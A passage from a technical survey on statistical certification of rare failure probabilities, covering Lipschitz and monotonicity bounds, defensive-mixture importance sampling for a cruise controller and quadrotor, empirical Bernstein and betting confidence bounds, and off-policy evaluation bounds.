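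In *Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function*, Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021) turn this idea into an algorithm for d inputs. A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a function can change. Their algorithm tests the centre of a cube of inputs and compares the result with the failure threshold. If the function can't cross the threshold anywhere in the cube, the whole cube is either safe or failing. Otherwise, the algorithm divides the cube into 2ᵈ smaller ones and repeats the test on each. For two or more inputs, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)), and Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate under their assumptions.

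Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many tests with three inputs, about a thousand times as many with eleven, and about 10⁶⁰ times as many with 200. The tester also has to know the constant or an upper limit on it. A proof in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows why knowing that a function is smooth, but not how smooth, is not enough. The proof runs an arbitrary search algorithm on a flat function, finds a small cube that the algorithm is likely to miss, and puts a steep bump there. If the constant is known, the tester can reuse existing data, no matter how the inputs were chosen. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) computes the smallest upper bound on the failure probability consistent with such data, the constant and the system's average performance.

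Some systems are monotone, meaning that raising any input variable can only make failure more likely. One safe test then shows that every point no higher in any coordinate is also safe, and one failure shows that every point no lower in any coordinate also fails. *Accelerated Monte Carlo Estimation of Exceedance Probabilities under Monotonicity Constraints* (Bousquet, 2010) describes how to place tests so that these safe and failing regions bound the failure probability from both sides. According to *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024), such bounds have supported safety analyses in industry.

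This method also weakens as inputs are added. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a safe test at 0.9 in every coordinate clears 81% of the space with two inputs but only 35% with ten. A false assumption can also make the result badly wrong. In the two-sided example, a tester who believed that only high values were dangerous could run one safe test just below 4, clear everything to the left of it, and wrongly certify a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. This would again miss the left-hand region, even though there is no sampling error.

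Knowing a system's structure can make hidden failures easier to rule out, and Wu and colleagues give an extreme example. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. If a system is known to be a parity function and an output of 1 means failure, it fails either never or on exactly half of all inputs. Seven random tests without a failure are then enough to certify, at 99% confidence, that it never fails. Proofs that part of the input space is safe also help, because they leave fewer inputs among which a failure cell could be hidden.

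Kaur describes a weaker kind of knowledge, the measured success rate of a search method. Suppose a team's search elicits harm from 90% of models with an elevated risk and from 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful search then shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if the harm rate were one in 1,000 for elevated-risk models and one in 2,000 for acceptable ones. But the team has to measure the 90% on reference models known to have the fault, and assume that the fault in the new model is equally easy to find. The final odds also depend on prior beliefs, so the method does not give a certified upper bound.

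### Whether real failures are so badly placed

An engineer may object that nobody hides failures in the cell the tester is least likely to check. Srivastava concedes that worst-case constructions do not show how typical trained models behave.

The argument also works without an adversary. Suppose the failures all lie in one of the 1/ε cells, chosen uniformly at random. Averaged over the cells, the probability that n independent tests all miss is still at least (1 − ε)ⁿ for every proposal. Extra tests in one cell have diminishing returns, so detection improves there by less than it worsens in the cells that get fewer tests. A proposal can beat plain Monte Carlo on average only if failures are more likely to lie where it concentrates its tests.

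Engineers often have good reasons to believe this. Strong gusts are more dangerous than weak ones, and a structure is more likely to collapse under a heavy load. But some failures come from the design itself. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, relies on a large lookup table, which engineers proposed to compress into a neural network. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions through an approximate model of an early version and found cases in which the original system also collides. Nobody had planted these failures, and a rule such as "stronger disturbances are worse" may not predict where a network's errors will appear. Test data can also underrepresent ordinary conditions, as in Srivastava's example of a self-driving car that encountered little snow in testing but whose owner drives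 in snow every day.

The engineer's objection is therefore a reason to use importance sampling with an explicit assumption. Wu and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions behind any guarantee, which for an upper bound on failures includes saying which failure locations the bound rules out. For the bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ from N(4,1), the assumption would be that the system has no failures below 4, or that their total probability is negligible. A reader could then ask what happens at −4, and a single test there would show that the assumption is false.

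## Viable starting states for a cruise controller and a quadrotor

To avoid assuming that all failures lie in the known region, a tester can draw a fixed share of the tests from the nominal distribution. These draws reach every region as often as normal use does. They also cap the importance weights, which a finite-sample bound needs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) build a certificate this way for two simulated control systems in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*.

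A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controlled system meets its specification, such as the distances and speeds from which a car can still brake in time. Engineers usually compute these sets from simplified models because computing them from detailed models is generally intractable. Some states in the set may therefore fail in a more realistic simulator. Dietrich and colleagues take a candidate set as given, choose a nominal distribution over it, and bound the probability that a starting state drawn from this distribution leads to a failure. Here the random input x is the starting state. The bound applies to the average over the set, so it does not show that any particular state is safe.

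### Searching for a failure-prone set

The method begins with a search for failures. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at untested points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Safe runs count as 0 and failures as 1, so a prediction of 0.5 marks the estimated boundary between them. With probability γ, the next test is a random point in the candidate set. Otherwise, it is the point with the lowest value of

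|prediction − 0.5| − κ · uncertainty

This score favours points that are near the estimated boundary or poorly explored, and κ sets the balance between the two. The random tests make the search less likely to concentrate on one stretch of the boundary.

Dietrich and colleagues then enclose the points that the model classifies as failures in a polytope, a region with flat sides, and define a uniform surrogate distribution over it. The polytope may include safe states. If the failures are scattered, several smaller polytopes fit them better.

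The search can miss a failure region, but the certificate remains valid as long as the tester fixes the surrogate before the final tests and computes the bound only from fresh draws.

### A ceiling on the weights

A share α of the final tests comes from the surrogate distribution s, and the rest comes from the nominal distribution:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

The surrogate's contribution is never negative, so q(x) is at least (1 − α) p(x), and therefore

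w(x) = p(x)/q(x) ≤ 1/(1 − α) = W

This weight ceiling holds at every input, however badly the surrogate fits. In the two-sided Gaussian example, drawing half the tests from the nominal distribution instead of N(4,1) reduces the weight at −3.6 from about 5 × 10⁹ to 2, and the second moment of a single weighted result from 5.8 × 10⁶ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) describes developing this construction for an electric utility that had to decide how much oil to stock for the winter. The model had about 900 random inputs, and a shortage required high demand together with low output from other plants. In a simplified version with a shortage probability of about 0.003, a mixture with a nominal share of one half was about 12 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo. A mixture with a component for each combination of months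 that could cause a shortage was 55 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo.

Defensive mixtures are still a standard comparison in rare-event work, for example in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). They limit how much a bad surrogate can cost. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, give the bound

variance of one weighted result ≤ W (σ² + αμ²)

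where σ² is the variance of one plain Monte Carlo result. For rare failures, αμ² is negligible, so a useless surrogate at a nominal share of one half can at most roughly double the variance. There is no similar limit in the other direction, and a defensive mixture can be much worse than a very good surrogate used alone.

Hesterberg generally used nominal shares between 0.1 and 0.5, which correspond to ceilings between 10 and 2. He was trying to reduce the variance of an estimate, but a certificate's bound also loosens as the ceiling rises, which favours a larger nominal share.

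### From the ceiling to a certificate

Each weighted result lies between 0 and W. Dividing by W gives a variable between 0 and 1, to which standard inequalities apply. Let Z̄ be the importance-sampling estimate. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the upper bound

Z̄ + W √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This margin ignores the variance, but Bennett's inequality uses it. For n independent results between 0 and 1 with variance v, it says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

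√(2v ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

The tester does not know v, however. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance v̂ at a small extra cost. They prove that, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

√v ≤ √v̂ + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1))

Either inequality can fail, so each gets half of δ and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). Substituting the limit on √v into Bennett's inequality gives √(2v̂ ln(2/δ)/n) plus two small terms. The first comes from the unknown variance and is at most 2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). The second is the remainder in Bennett's inequality and is at most ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)). Their sum is at most 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

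Multiplying by W returns to the original scale. With V as the sample variance of the weighted results, the certified upper bound is

U = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

W drops out of the middle term because V already contains the weights. Dietrich and colleagues put the two margins under a single square root in their printed theorem, but keep them separate in the proof, as here. For the quadrotor below, the printed version would give a bound of about 0.02 instead of 0.014.

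The inequality is mainly useful for weighted results. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) applies it to unweighted samples to check the approximation error of a learned predictive controller. Each sample either passes or fails, so an exact binomial bound would be at least as tight.

### The two experiments

In the cruise-control experiment, a car follows another and must brake to avoid hitting it. Dietrich and colleagues computed the candidate set for hard braking at 8 m/s², then simulated cars that brake at only 3 m/s². The nominal distribution was uniform over the candidate set, and a run failed if the cars collided within ten seconds. Plain Monte Carlo with 100 million runs gave an estimated failure probability of 0.00845. The failures lay in a small region near the edge of the set. The importance-sampling bound approached the true value faster and more steadily than the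 exact binomial bound from plain Monte Carlo runs.

When the nominal and surrogate distributions are both uniform, a test can have only two possible weights. If the learned polytope covers 1% of the candidate set and half the tests come from the surrogate, a failure inside the polytope has a weight of about 0.02 and one outside it has a weight of 2. Each failure that the search missed therefore moves the estimate about a hundred times as much as one that it found.

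The quadrotor has a 12-dimensional state. It must be above 0.92 m after the first second and stay below 1.5 m for the whole five-second run. Failures depend only on the states related to height, so they are scattered across the other dimensions, and the learned set missed some of them. Dietrich and colleagues set the surrogate share to 0.15, which makes the nominal share 0.85 and W about 1.18. With a million tests and δ of one in a million, they report these values:

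| Quadrotor | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Reference estimate, 100 million plain runs | 0.0137 |
| Importance-sampling bound | 0.0138 |
| Exact binomial bound | 0.0143 |

The importance-sampling bound is slightly lower than the formula suggests. Even with an ideal surrogate, which would reproduce the distribution of failures in normal use, the middle term would be about 0.00017 and the last term about 0.00004, for a typical bound of 0.0139. If the surrogate missed a tenth of the failures, the bound would be about 0.0140. Rounding and a slightly low estimate may explain part of the difference. All of these values are lower than the binomial bound. Plain testing would need about seven million runs to reach 0.0139, and Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.0168 from the same million weighted tests.

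Both systems fail often by the standards of safety engineering. The quadrotor fails about once in 73 runs and the cruise controller about once in 118, so a million plain runs of the quadrotor would produce about 13,700 failures. The comparison also leaves out the simulator runs that the Gaussian process needs for its search.

DNV, an assurance company that employs one of the co-authors, acknowledges in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the certificate, like any bound from simulated runs, depends on the simulator and the nominal distribution. The distribution matters a great deal for the cruise controller because its failures lie near the edge of the candidate set. The failure probability could be much higher for drivers who often follow closely than under a uniform distribution.

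### How fast the bound converges

Dietrich and colleagues argue that V approaches zero when the proposal matches the failure region precisely, and that the bound then converges as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for plain Monte Carlo. The cruise experiment seems to support this. On logarithmic axes, the importance-sampling bound approached the true value with a slope close to −1, and the binomial bound with a slope near −0.5.

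But with a fixed surrogate share, V does not approach zero. Suppose the surrogate is ideal, so that s(x) = p(x)/μ on the failure set. The fraction of tests that fail is then r = α + (1 − α)μ, and every failure has the same weight, μ/r. The variance of a single weighted result is

(μ/r)² · r(1 − r) = μ²(1/r − 1) ≈ μ²(1/α − 1)

if μ is much smaller than α. This variance comes from the random number of failures in the sample. At α = 0.15, the standard deviation of a single result is more than twice μ, however many tests there are. The middle term of the bound therefore shrinks as 1/√n and eventually determines the rate. Moving α towards 1 would reduce the variance, but W would then grow without limit.

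The slope of −1 comes instead from the last term of the bound, which shrinks as 1/n and dominates at first. For the cruise controller's failure probability, an ideal surrogate with a share of one half, and δ = 10⁻⁶, the last term is larger than the middle term until n passes two million. The slope is about −0.95 at 20,000 tests and about −0.75 at two million, and then approaches −0.5. A slope close to −1 thus reflects the shrinking last term, which is a fixed penalty divided by n. Below about 23,000 tests, this term is so large that the exact binomial bound from plain runs is lower.

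The formula also suggests why the surrogate share had little effect in this experiment. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the last term 1.8 times as large but cuts the middle term to about a third, so the changes partly offset each other.

A tester could shrink the nominal share as the number of tests grows. *Safe adaptive importance sampling* (Delyon and Portier, 2019) does something similar with a heavy-tailed safe component, and proves that the estimate attains the same variance as the best possible proposal, but only asymptotically. In the certificate, a smaller nominal share means a larger W. With an ideal surrogate, the best compromise is a nominal share proportional to n^(−1/3), which gives a rate of n^(−2/3), slower than 1/n.

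Another option is to fix the number of tests from each component, as Hesterberg recommends. For the quadrotor with an ideal surrogate, this would cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 12. Maurer and Pontil's inequality still holds, because it requires independent results but not identically distributed ones. But their sample variance pools all the results, so it still includes the difference between the components, and the certificate hardly improves.

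Control variates work better. A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that the tester uses to cancel noise in the estimate. In 2000, Owen and Zhou proposed using the mixture's own components for this, and Owen notes that the variance then falls to zero if any component is perfect. In a defensive mixture, s(x)/q(x) has a mean of exactly 1, so the tester can subtract

β (s(x)/q(x) − 1)

from each weighted result without changing the mean. With an ideal surrogate and β = μ, every result equals μ. If β comes from a pilot experiment and is 10% off, 1% of the variance remains. The adjusted results lie in a range of width W + β/α, so the empirical Bernstein bound still applies with that width in place of W, as long as the tester fixes β before the final tests. For the quadrotor, an ideal surrogate with this adjustment would give a bound of about 0.01376, most of whose margin comes from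 the last term.

### What the last term costs

At 99% confidence, the last term is about 12.4W/n regardless of the test results, and W is at least 1. At the quadrotor's nominal share of 0.85, a bound of one in a million therefore requires at least 14.5 million tests, even if the surrogate is perfect and the estimate has no variance. Plain Monte Carlo gives the same bound with 4.6 million runs if none of them fails.

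In the quadrotor experiment, the last term was only about 0.3% of μ, because μ was large. The term matters more for systems that rarely fail. At 99% confidence, with a nominal share of 0.85 and an ideal surrogate, the certificate is typically tighter than the exact binomial bound only if the same number of plain runs would produce more than about 27 failures. With a nominal share of one half, that threshold rises to about 90.

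The two-sided Gaussian example is far below that point, since 10,000 plain runs produce about two failures on average. Suppose the tester draws half of 10,000 tests from N(4,1) and half from the nominal distribution. At 99% confidence, the last term alone is

7 · 2 · ln(200)/(3 · 9,999) ≈ 0.0025

which is thirteen times μ.

About 2,500 of the tests fail on the right, each with a weight below 0.0007. In 45% of experiments, no test fails on the left. The estimate is then about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, as low as with N(4,1) alone, but the certified bound is 0.0025, which is still above μ. In another 36% of experiments, exactly one test fails on the left, which adds 0.0002 to the estimate and raises the bound to about 0.0034. The defensive mixture has replaced a false bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ with a valid one that is too loose to be very useful.

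The tester would do better to discard the draws from N(4,1). If none of the 5,000 nominal draws fails, the exact binomial bound from those draws alone is 0.00092.

### Betting bounds and the remaining floor

Part of the last term comes from the inequality and can be avoided. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain tighter bounds from a betting game. Let Yᵢ be the weighted results divided by W, so that they lie between 0 and 1. To check whether their mean could be m, the statistician starts with a capital of 1 and, before each test, bets that the result will be below m. After n tests, the capital is

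K(m) = ∏ (1 + bᵢ(m − Yᵢ))

Each stake bᵢ can depend on earlier results and must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − m), so that the capital never becomes negative. If the mean is m, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of ending with 1/δ or more is at most δ. The statistician can therefore rule out every m at which the capital reaches 1/δ. W times the largest remaining m is a certified upper bound on μ. Some versions of the game also allow early stopping, but n is fixed here.

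With many failures in the data, the improvement is modest. According to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), Maurer and Pontil's even split of δ makes their interval longer than necessary in large samples, by about 11% at 95% confidence and about 7% at 99%. Shekhar and Ramdas prove in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) that the betting interval avoids this excess length and, in large samples, is no wider than a Bernstein interval computed with the true variance. They also derive a minimum width for any valid interval, and the betting interval is within a factor of about two of that minimum, apart from a logarithmic term.

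For rare failures, the gain in the last term is more important. Suppose every result is zero. Each test then multiplies the capital by 1 + bᵢm, which is less than 1/(1 − m) because of the limit on the stake. After n tests, the capital is below (1 − m)^(−n), so the game cannot rule out any m smaller than 1 − δ^(1/n). The upper bound on μ is therefore at least

W (1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ W ln(1/δ)/n

This bound is W times the exact binomial bound for n plain runs without a failure. At 99% confidence it is 4.6W/n, compared with 12.4W/n for the empirical Bernstein bound. At the quadrotor's nominal share, certifying a failure probability of at most one in a million would take at least 5.4 million tests instead of 14.5 million.

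Stakes close to the limit are risky because a single failure with weight W would lose nearly all the capital. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest capping stakes at half or three-quarters of the limit. With a cap of three-quarters, the bound in the two-sided example is about 0.0013 if no test fails on the left and 0.0016 if one does.

The table compares 99% bounds for the two-sided example when none of the draws from the nominal distribution fails. "Mixture" means 5,000 draws from N(4,1) and 5,000 from the nominal distribution.

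| Tests and method | Upper bound | Bound divided by μ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, Hoeffding | 0.030 | 160 |
| Mixture, empirical Bernstein | 0.0025 | 13 |
| Mixture, betting at three-quarters of the limit | 0.0013 | 6.6 |
| Mixture, betting close to the limit | 0.00095 | 5.0 |
| The 5,000 nominal draws alone, exact binomial | 0.00092 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 plain runs, exact binomial | 0.00046 | 2.4 |

A better inequality cannot remove the floor of W ln(1/δ)/n. If the surrogate almost never samples some failure region, only the roughly n/W nominal draws can land in it. By the hidden-cell argument, n/W tests without a failure cannot rule out a region whose nominal probability is below about W ln(1/δ)/n. To get below the floor, the tester needs a smaller limit on the weights wherever failures could occur. A defensive mixture that allows for failures anywhere cannot bring that limit below 1.

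## Judging a new policy from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation is a branch of reinforcement learning that estimates how well a new decision policy would perform, using records of another policy's decisions. A company can use it to assess a new rule for choosing advertisements before any customer sees the results. The records usually exist already, so the analyst can't limit the weights by drawing a share of the data from the nominal distribution. Researchers have therefore developed bounds that need no weight ceiling. Most are lower bounds on a reward, which are much less useful for bounding the probability of a rare failure from above.

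The target policy is the one being evaluated and corresponds to the nominal distribution p. The behaviour policy is the one that made the recorded decisions and corresponds to the proposal q. The weight of a recorded run is again a product of one ratio per step, which is the target policy's probability for the action taken divided by the behaviour policy's. With continuous actions, the weight may have no upper limit. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, point out that this happens with two normal distributions whenever the target has the larger variance.

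### Truncated weights

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a lower bound on the target policy's expected return, where the return is the total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They truncate the weighted returns, replacing each value X with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. Truncation can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. Y lies between 0 and c, so the empirical Bernstein bound applies, with c in place of the weight ceiling and the margins subtracted from the average. Lowering c shrinks the bound's last term but removes more of the mean. The analyst has to choose c without looking at the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it from one-twentieth of the runs and compute the bound from the rest. The returns must also be nonnegative. *A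 Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that if rewards can be negative, the analyst first has to shift them by a known lower limit.

Truncation can make the bound much tighter. One test used 100,000 runs of a simplified mountain-car problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Truncating at a threshold near 100 gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. Without truncation, the empirical Bernstein bound was −129,703 and Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000, both uninformative because the true value cannot be negative.

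Thomas and colleagues also evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 decisions, and the new one would earn about 0.086. With data from two million recorded visitors, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's clicks per visitor was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With five million, the bound rose to 0.0803.

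### Why truncation spoils an upper bound

Truncation is unsafe for bounding a failure probability μ from above, because it lowers the mean of the weighted failures, and an upper bound on the lowered mean may be below μ.

In the two-sided Gaussian example with proposal N(4,1), every failure on the right has a weight below 0.0004. A threshold of 0.01 therefore changes nothing in the data, and 10,000 draws give a 99% upper bound of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. This is a correct bound on the truncated mean but only a quarter of μ. Truncation cuts the weight of a failure at −3.6 from five billion to 0.01, which removes almost all of the left-hand region's contribution.

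The tester can get a valid upper bound by applying truncation to the safe runs instead. Let g(x) = 1 for a safe run and 0 for a failure. The probability of safe behaviour is 1 − μ, and it is the mean of a nonnegative quantity, so the method of Thomas and colleagues can bound it from below. If L is that lower bound, then

U = 1 − L

is a certified upper bound on μ.

This works even if the proposal never visits some inputs. The mean of the weighted safe runs is an integral over only those inputs where q is positive:

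E_q[w(X) g(X)] = ∫ g(x) p(x) dx over {q(x) > 0}

= (1 − μ) − P(safe and q = 0)

≤ 1 − μ

The probability in the second line is taken under p. Safe inputs that the proposal can't reach are missing from the integral, so the bound treats them as failures. Thomas and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for returns in an appendix, for actions that the behaviour policy never takes. The whole chain is then

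L ≤ E_q[min(w g, c)] ≤ E_q[w g] ≤ 1 − μ

where only the first inequality can fail, with probability at most δ.

The result is valid but can be very loose. In the two-sided example with N(4,1) and 10,000 draws, the best threshold is about 25. The truncated mean is then about 0.18, although the true probability of safe behaviour is 0.9998. Subtracting the two margins of the empirical Bernstein bound, 0.05 and 0.03, gives L of about 0.10, so the upper bound on μ is about 0.90. With a million draws, the upper bound would still be about 0.52.

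N(4,1) was chosen to produce failures, so it puts only about 0.003% of its draws below zero, where half of the nominal distribution lies. The safe-run bound requires evidence that those inputs are safe. The best proposal for this bound is close to the nominal distribution. Because the bound assumes nothing about where failures lie, the hidden-cell argument applies to it, and no proposal can make it better than plain Monte Carlo in the worst case.

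A tester who can evaluate both densities everywhere has another option, which is to keep the weighted failures and add back whatever truncation might have removed:

μ ≤ E_q[min(w, c) f] + E_q[max(w − c, 0)]

The last term does not depend on the system, so the tester can calculate it without running any tests. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar correction in one of the methods it compares, which adds a constant to the denominator of each weight and allows for the resulting bias. In the two-sided example, a threshold of 55 removes a probability of 0.77, and the upper bound is about 0.835. With a defensive mixture, nothing is removed once c reaches the weight ceiling, and the bound becomes the ordinary empirical Bernstein bound.

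### Bounds from a known divergence

Metelli and colleagues avoid truncation by using the second moment of the weights,

d₂ = E_q[w(X)²]

which is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2 between p and q. It equals 1 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Their bound takes three steps:

1. For a reward f whose absolute value is at most m, the variance of one weighted result is at most E_q[w²f²], which is at most m²d₂.
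2. The variance of the average of n independent results is therefore at most m²d₂/n.
3. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, limits how often an average can miss its mean by a given distance when its variance is known.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is then at least

estimate − m √((1 − δ) d₂/(δn))

Cantelli's inequality holds in both directions, so adding the margin instead of subtracting it gives a certified upper bound. The bound needs no weight ceiling because d₂ is computed from the two densities rather than from the sample, so it includes the huge weights on the left-hand side even if no draw lands there.

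For N(4,1), d₂ is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million. With 10,000 draws, the 99% upper bound is about 297, and getting it below 1 would take almost 900 million draws. Metelli and colleagues describe n/d₂ as the effective sample size, which here is about a thousandth of a draw. The usual estimate of effective sample size, computed from the weights in the sample, is around ten.

The bound is loose even when the distributions match. With 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, d₂ is 1 and the margin is still about 0.1. This is partly because the bound has a factor of 1/δ under the square root, where an empirical Bernstein bound has a logarithm. The first step also allows for a reward of size m on every run, so the margin doesn't shrink when failures are rare. Metelli and colleagues wanted the formula mainly for training policies. Their algorithm turns the constants into a single adjustable penalty for moving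 the new policy too far from the recorded data.

The table compares 99% upper bounds for the two-sided example with 10,000 draws. The first three rows use N(4,1), and the last gives the bound if no plain run fails.

| Method | What the user must know | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs with truncated weights | The weight of each draw | 0.90 |
| Truncated failures plus the removed probability | Both densities everywhere | 0.835 |
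| Rényi divergence | d₂ and the largest possible reward | 297 |
| Plain Monte Carlo, exact binomial | Nothing about weights | 0.00046 |

Other methods assume something weaker than a bounded second moment. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) assumes only that the weighted reward has a bounded moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. Its bound on the reward lost by choosing the wrong policy shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is 1/√n when ε is 1. The user still needs a limit on the moment to calculate a number from such a result.

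### How much of the failure probability has large weights

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, ask what determines the necessary sample size when even the second moment may be infinite. Applied to failures, their main quantity is the share of failures in normal use whose weight is at least Mμ. They call this the coverage at M, which is unrelated to the coverage of a confidence interval. Its average over all levels from 0 to M falls towards zero as M grows. For a relative error of ε, the sample size has to be of order M/ε, where M is large enough to bring this average below a small multiple of ε. They prove that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

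In the two-sided example, coverage for N(4,1) is about 0.83 at every M from 2 to 28 trillion, so the required number of draws is again in the tens of trillions or more.

The same results can be written in terms of f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. What a user can conclude depends on how strongly the chosen divergence penalizes large density ratios:

- The total variation distance barely penalizes them, and knowing it may not guarantee an accurate estimate from any finite sample.
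- If the user knows only the relative entropy D, the required sample size can be exponential in D/ε.
- With the chi-squared divergence, which is the second moment of the density ratio minus 1, a sample proportional to that divergence divided by ε² is enough.

Even when the relative entropy is modest, a sizeable share of failures can have extreme importance weights, and a smaller share is enough to matter when the user wants a smaller error.

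Block and Shetty also show that it can be cheaper to avoid a low estimate than to get an accurate one, which is useful for an upper bound. Let s be the share of failures with weights above Mμ, and choose an ε larger than s. Weighted results below (1 − ε)μ contribute at most (1 − ε)μ to the mean, and those above Mμ contribute sμ. The rest of the mean has to come from results in between, none of which exceeds Mμ. So

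P(w f ≥ (1 − ε)μ) ≥ (ε − s)/M

under the proposal. After M ln(1/δ)/(ε − s) draws, the largest weighted failure is at least (1 − ε)μ with probability at least 1 − δ, and dividing it by 1 − ε gives a certified upper bound. Block and Shetty use a high quantile instead of the maximum, which also limits how far too high the estimate can be.

All of these quantities except d₂ describe the failures. A black-box tester can calculate a divergence between p and q, but the share of failures with large weights depends on where the system fails. Someone who has seen only the right-hand failures of the two-sided system would estimate s to be zero.

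### The self-normalized estimate

Many practitioners divide the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of draws:

μ̃ = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This self-normalized estimate is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it always lies between the smallest and largest reward. Its variance is finite even if the weights have no upper limit, but it is biased. With a single draw, the weight cancels and the estimate is the reward under the behaviour policy. For N(4,1) in the two-sided example, this single-draw estimate has an expected value of one-half, about 2,600 times μ. The bias usually becomes negligible as n grows.

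A single large weight can dominate both sums, so an ordinary inequality for averages does not apply. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, instead measure how much the estimate would change if one draw were replaced by a fresh one. Their inequality does not require bounded weights, and they use it to derive a lower bound on a policy's value without truncating the weights. The user has to know d₂, the second moment of the weights. When d₂ is 8.9 million, as it is for N(4,1), their bound stays at zero until there are more than 400 million draws.

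Kuzborskij and colleagues then developed a tighter version for contextual bandits, systems that see a context, such as a user's profile, choose one action and observe the reward for that action only. Let v be the target policy's expected reward, v̂ its self-normalized estimate and Z the sum of the weights. For any x of at least 2, with probability at least 1 − 2e⁻ˣ,

v ≥ B · max(v̂ − ε, 0) − √(x/(2n))

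The proof deals separately with three sources of error.

1. **Random actions.** Replace the k-th recorded action with a fresh one from the behaviour policy, in the same context. Let w′ₖ be its weight and Z′ₖ the new sum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate changes by at most wₖ/Z + w′ₖ/Z′ₖ. Let V be the sum of the squares of these limits, averaged over the replacement and all later actions, and let U be the average of V over all the actions. The inequality of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári then gives

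ε = √(2(V + U)(x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)))

2. **Bias.** Suppose that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The expected estimate can then exceed the average value over the recorded contexts by at most a factor of 1/B. Here B is the smaller of 1 and 1/E[n/Z₋], where Z₋ is the smallest sum of weights that remains after leaving out one decision. B is 1 or slightly less if the policies are similar, and falls as they move apart.

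3. **Random contexts.** The recorded contexts are themselves a sample. Hoeffding's inequality allows for this with the last term, √(x/(2n)).

The user must be able to calculate both policies' probabilities for every action in each recorded context, but does not need to know the distribution of contexts or how rewards arise. Calculating V, U and B exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many actions, so Kuzborskij and colleagues estimate them by repeatedly drawing new actions from the behaviour policy. A complete guarantee must also account for the error in this simulation.

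A correction to the original proof added the condition of one rewarded action per context. The proof's bias step used an inequality that requires the weighted rewards to increase with the weights, but they may not, because the action determines both the weight and the reward. It is still an open question whether the original step holds in general. In the experiments, the corrected B was usually only a few percentage points lower than the original, but for one policy on the smallest dataset it was 0.56 instead of 0.82.

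### What the experiments found

Kuzborskij and colleagues first tested their bound on synthetic data with 10,000 recorded decisions and an effective sample size of 655. They repeated the experiment 100 times at each confidence level. Their bound and three other finite-sample bounds were below the true value every time, and theirs was considerably tighter than the other three at error probabilities of 10% or less. A fifth method, based on empirical likelihood, came very close to the true value, but its guarantee is only asymptotic and it exceeded the true value too often at high confidence levels.

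They then used each method to choose among three policies by picking the one with the highest lower bound. The best policy had an average reward of 1.000 on the synthetic data.

| Average reward of the chosen policy | 5,000 decisions | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized bound | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bound with a constant added to the weights' denominators | 0.710 | 0.837 | 0.900 |
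| Empirical likelihood | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.883 |

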